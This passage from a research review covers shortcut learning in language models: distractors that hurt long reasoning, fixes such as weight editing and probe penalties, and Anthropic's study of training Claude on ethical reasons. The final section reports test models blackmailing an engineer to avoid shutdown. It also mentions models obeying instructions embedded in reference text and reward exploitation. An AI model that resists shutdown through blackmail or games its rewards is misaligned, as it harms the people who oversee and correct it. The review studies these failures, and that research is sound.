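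CLIP behaved differently. When every training picture carried a patch specific to its class, fine-tuning only the image encoder with LoRA produced gaps of 77 to 89 points. Fine-tuning the whole model with captions usually produced gaps of less than a tenth of a point. Mateos Salles suggests that the captions, which never mention the patch, keep the image encoder from using it. But Wang, Lin and colleagues found that captions gave CLIP no extra protection against coloured backgrounds, so captions may not protect against other cues.

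Models also learn shortcuts under full fine-tuning, as BERT's results on HANS showed, so the thesis is better evidence that LoRA doesn't protect against them than that LoRA causes them.

### When longer reasoning helps and when it hurts

Writing out steps can override a shortcut when a model's first answer is wrong but it can work out the right one. This probably explains why step-by-step prompts helped Llama 2 on the HANS tests and reduced position bias. The benefit is often partial. In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026), a step-by-step prompt weakened GPT models' tendency to see links between unrelated things, but their ratings of conspiracy beliefs were still 13.9 percentage points higher than people's. A reminder not to infer unsupported correlations lowered the ratings by 17% to 26%.

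When a model's first answer is already right, longer reasoning gives irrelevant material more chances to affect it. Gema and colleagues asked models simple counting questions, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, and added irrelevant probabilities or computer code to the prompts. The correct answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy on the probability version fell to between 85% and 90% when the prompt asked for long reasoning.

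The researchers also sampled five answers to each question and compared the shortest reasoning with the longest. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1's accuracy was 70% for the shortest and 30% for the longest. A model that has already gone wrong may write more as it tries to recover, so this is weaker evidence that length causes errors than the decline in Opus 4, where the researchers changed the requested length themselves.

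Familiar wording caused some errors. One question stated that in a room of n people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer was one, but models recognised the birthday paradox and tried to solve it, and longer answers gave them more room to apply a memorised solution. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy, most clearly for o3, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise.

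When predicting students' grades without examples, Claude Opus 4 gave less weight to study time and more to sleep and stress as its reasoning grew longer. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini also became less accurate, while Qwen3-32B improved. With examples in the prompt, reasoning length made almost no difference for most models. Accuracy also stayed high on ordinary school mathematics and on GSM-IC, a version with irrelevant sentences added. Asking for more reasoning helped several models on logic puzzles, which quick answers rarely solve.

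*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) later found similar effects in other models by adding distracting text to eleven tests. Text written to resemble the question lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score from 77.8 to 48.0 and gpt-oss-120b's from 72.0 to 50.2. Longer reasoning was associated with lower accuracy. The largest reported loss, 80.6% for an 8-billion-parameter model, is partly due to the use of a harmonic mean, which gives low scores extra influence. An ordinary average of the same scores falls by about 45%. Gemini lost 4.5 points on competition mathematics but 51 on one set of document questions, where a misleading passage can look like evidence.

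*The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) tests whether models ignore instructions embedded in a reference text, which they should not follow. With thinking mode off, larger Qwen3 models were worse at this than smaller ones. Thinking made models with up to about 32 billion parameters even worse, but it helped larger mixture-of-experts models, which activate only some of their parameters for each token. The models in both studies date from 2025. GPT-5.4, a newer model, lost more accuracy to typing errors when it reasoned at length.

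Long reasoning can fail when the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it, as *Thinking Long, but Short* (2026) describes. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), extra computation helps most when it produces varied attempts and the system can judge them reliably. Accuracy on the altered pictures rose with longer thinking and then fell, which fits this account.

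Lee and colleagues also tried to reduce the problem by training on examples with distractors. With distractors that resembled the question, Qwen3-4B averaged 24.6 before training and 16.7 after supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only right answers raised the average to 31.5, and adding a reward for picking out the useful information in the reasoning raised it to 33.4. With random documents as distractors, most of the gain came from the added reward.

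### Removing shortcuts after training

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SWEET*, edited the weights of reasoning models directly. For each model, they collected up to 20 mathematics problems that it solved correctly in the original version but not after they added an irrelevant clause. They recorded the model's internal activity on both versions and found the directions in which it differed. One comparison used the places in the same reasoning text where the clause most changed the next word, and the other used averages over whole answers. They then removed those directions from the output of the neurons and attention heads that contributed to them:

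W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W,

where W holds a component's output weights, d is a direction of length one and I is the identity matrix. If d is (0, 1) and a neuron writes (3, 4), the edited neuron writes (3, 0).

The experiments tested five open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on five sets of mathematics problems. The table compares the edit with two methods that only shorten the reasoning.

| Method | Original problems | With an irrelevant clause | Change in length with the clause |
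|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 65.2% | 53.7% | – |
| Limit on reasoning length | 65.3% | 62.4% | −46.5% |
| SEAL (steers the reasoning) | 67.8% | 62.7% | −27.0% |
| SWEET | 67.2% | 65.5% | −23.3% |

Shortening the reasoning achieved about three-quarters of SWEET's gain on the altered problems. Much of the loss therefore came from overlong reasoning, not from the clause itself. The edit requires no training, but it needs calibration data and extra computation, and it sometimes lowers accuracy. One 8-billion-parameter model fell from 73.5% to 71.3% on the original GSM-Symbolic problems.

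The words most associated with the first kind of direction included "also", "additionally" and "given", which can introduce relevant conditions too. Accuracy on the original problems partly checks whether the edited models still use such conditions. A stricter test would add a relevant clause in the same style. Consistency training could also lead models to ignore relevant information, since it made them follow cues less without making them better at choosing which to follow.

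*Mitigating Query Shortcuts in Chain-of-Thought with Context-Aware Decoding* (Yamaguchi, 2026) changed how the model picks its final answer without changing its weights. The method compares the probability of each possible next token with and without the written reasoning, and favours tokens that the reasoning made more likely. This raised accuracy on five benchmarks and made the answers depend more on the reasoning. It requires a second probability calculation for each token of the answer, and it can't help when the reasoning contains the error.

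Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, tried to prevent shortcuts during fine-tuning. He fitted two simple classifiers, or probes, to a model's internal activity, one to detect the right label and one to detect the spurious cue. If the probes rely on similar directions, the cue is likely to influence the answer, so the training penalises that similarity. The models were 1-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. In one task, 99% of the training examples had negative reviews in capitals and positive ones in lower case.

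| Cue in 99% of training examples | Model | Accuracy without the cue, ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital letters | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Capital letters | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% |
| Word overlap in MNLI | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% |
| Word overlap in MNLI | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% |

The gain is exactly 10.0 points in all four cases, which is unlikely for separate training runs, and each result comes from a single random seed. The figures need replication before anyone relies on them. Accuracy on the word-overlap task was measured on a balanced test set, in which overlap did not predict the label.

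The penalty did not help with a third cue, the prefix "Speaker 1:" or "Speaker 2:", because the two probes already relied on almost unrelated directions. Yet at the highest level of bias, Llama's accuracy was about 30 points lower without that prefix than with it, twice the gap for word overlap. Checking for similar directions can therefore miss shortcuts. The method also requires the developer to know the cue in advance and label it.

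### Training on cases or on reasons

Anthropic met a related problem when it trained Claude to behave well in fictional ethical dilemmas. In some tests, a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 conversations in which the assistant declined to misbehave in similar dilemmas. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour on the tests only from 22% to 15%. When the training answers also explained the ethical reasons for the choice, the rate fell to about 3%.

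Training on conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice produced an equally large improvement. This training used 3 million tokens, 1/28 as many as the largest set of test-like dilemmas. The model trained on advice also did better on a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour, whereas training on test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on held-out audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained on test-like cases and almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

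A model could fit the training conversations by learning to behave well in general or only in stories of this kind. The test does not distinguish these two rules, just as an ordinary test set does not distinguish recognising cows from recognising pasture. Anthropic gives a similar explanation in its work on "model spec midtraining", in which a model reads documents about the intended principles before it trains on examples of good behaviour.

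The advice data worked only when the answers were good. The misbehaviour rate was 19% without a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Models can also learn reasons from other kinds of text. In another experiment, documents about the constitution, combined with stories about AIs that behave well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories did not target blackmail.

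Kutasov and colleagues ran most of these experiments on small and mid-sized Claude models, and they do not fully understand why the documents work better than conversations. They also don't expect these methods to stop a model from learning to exploit faulty rewards during reinforcement learning, where training rewards the shortcut.
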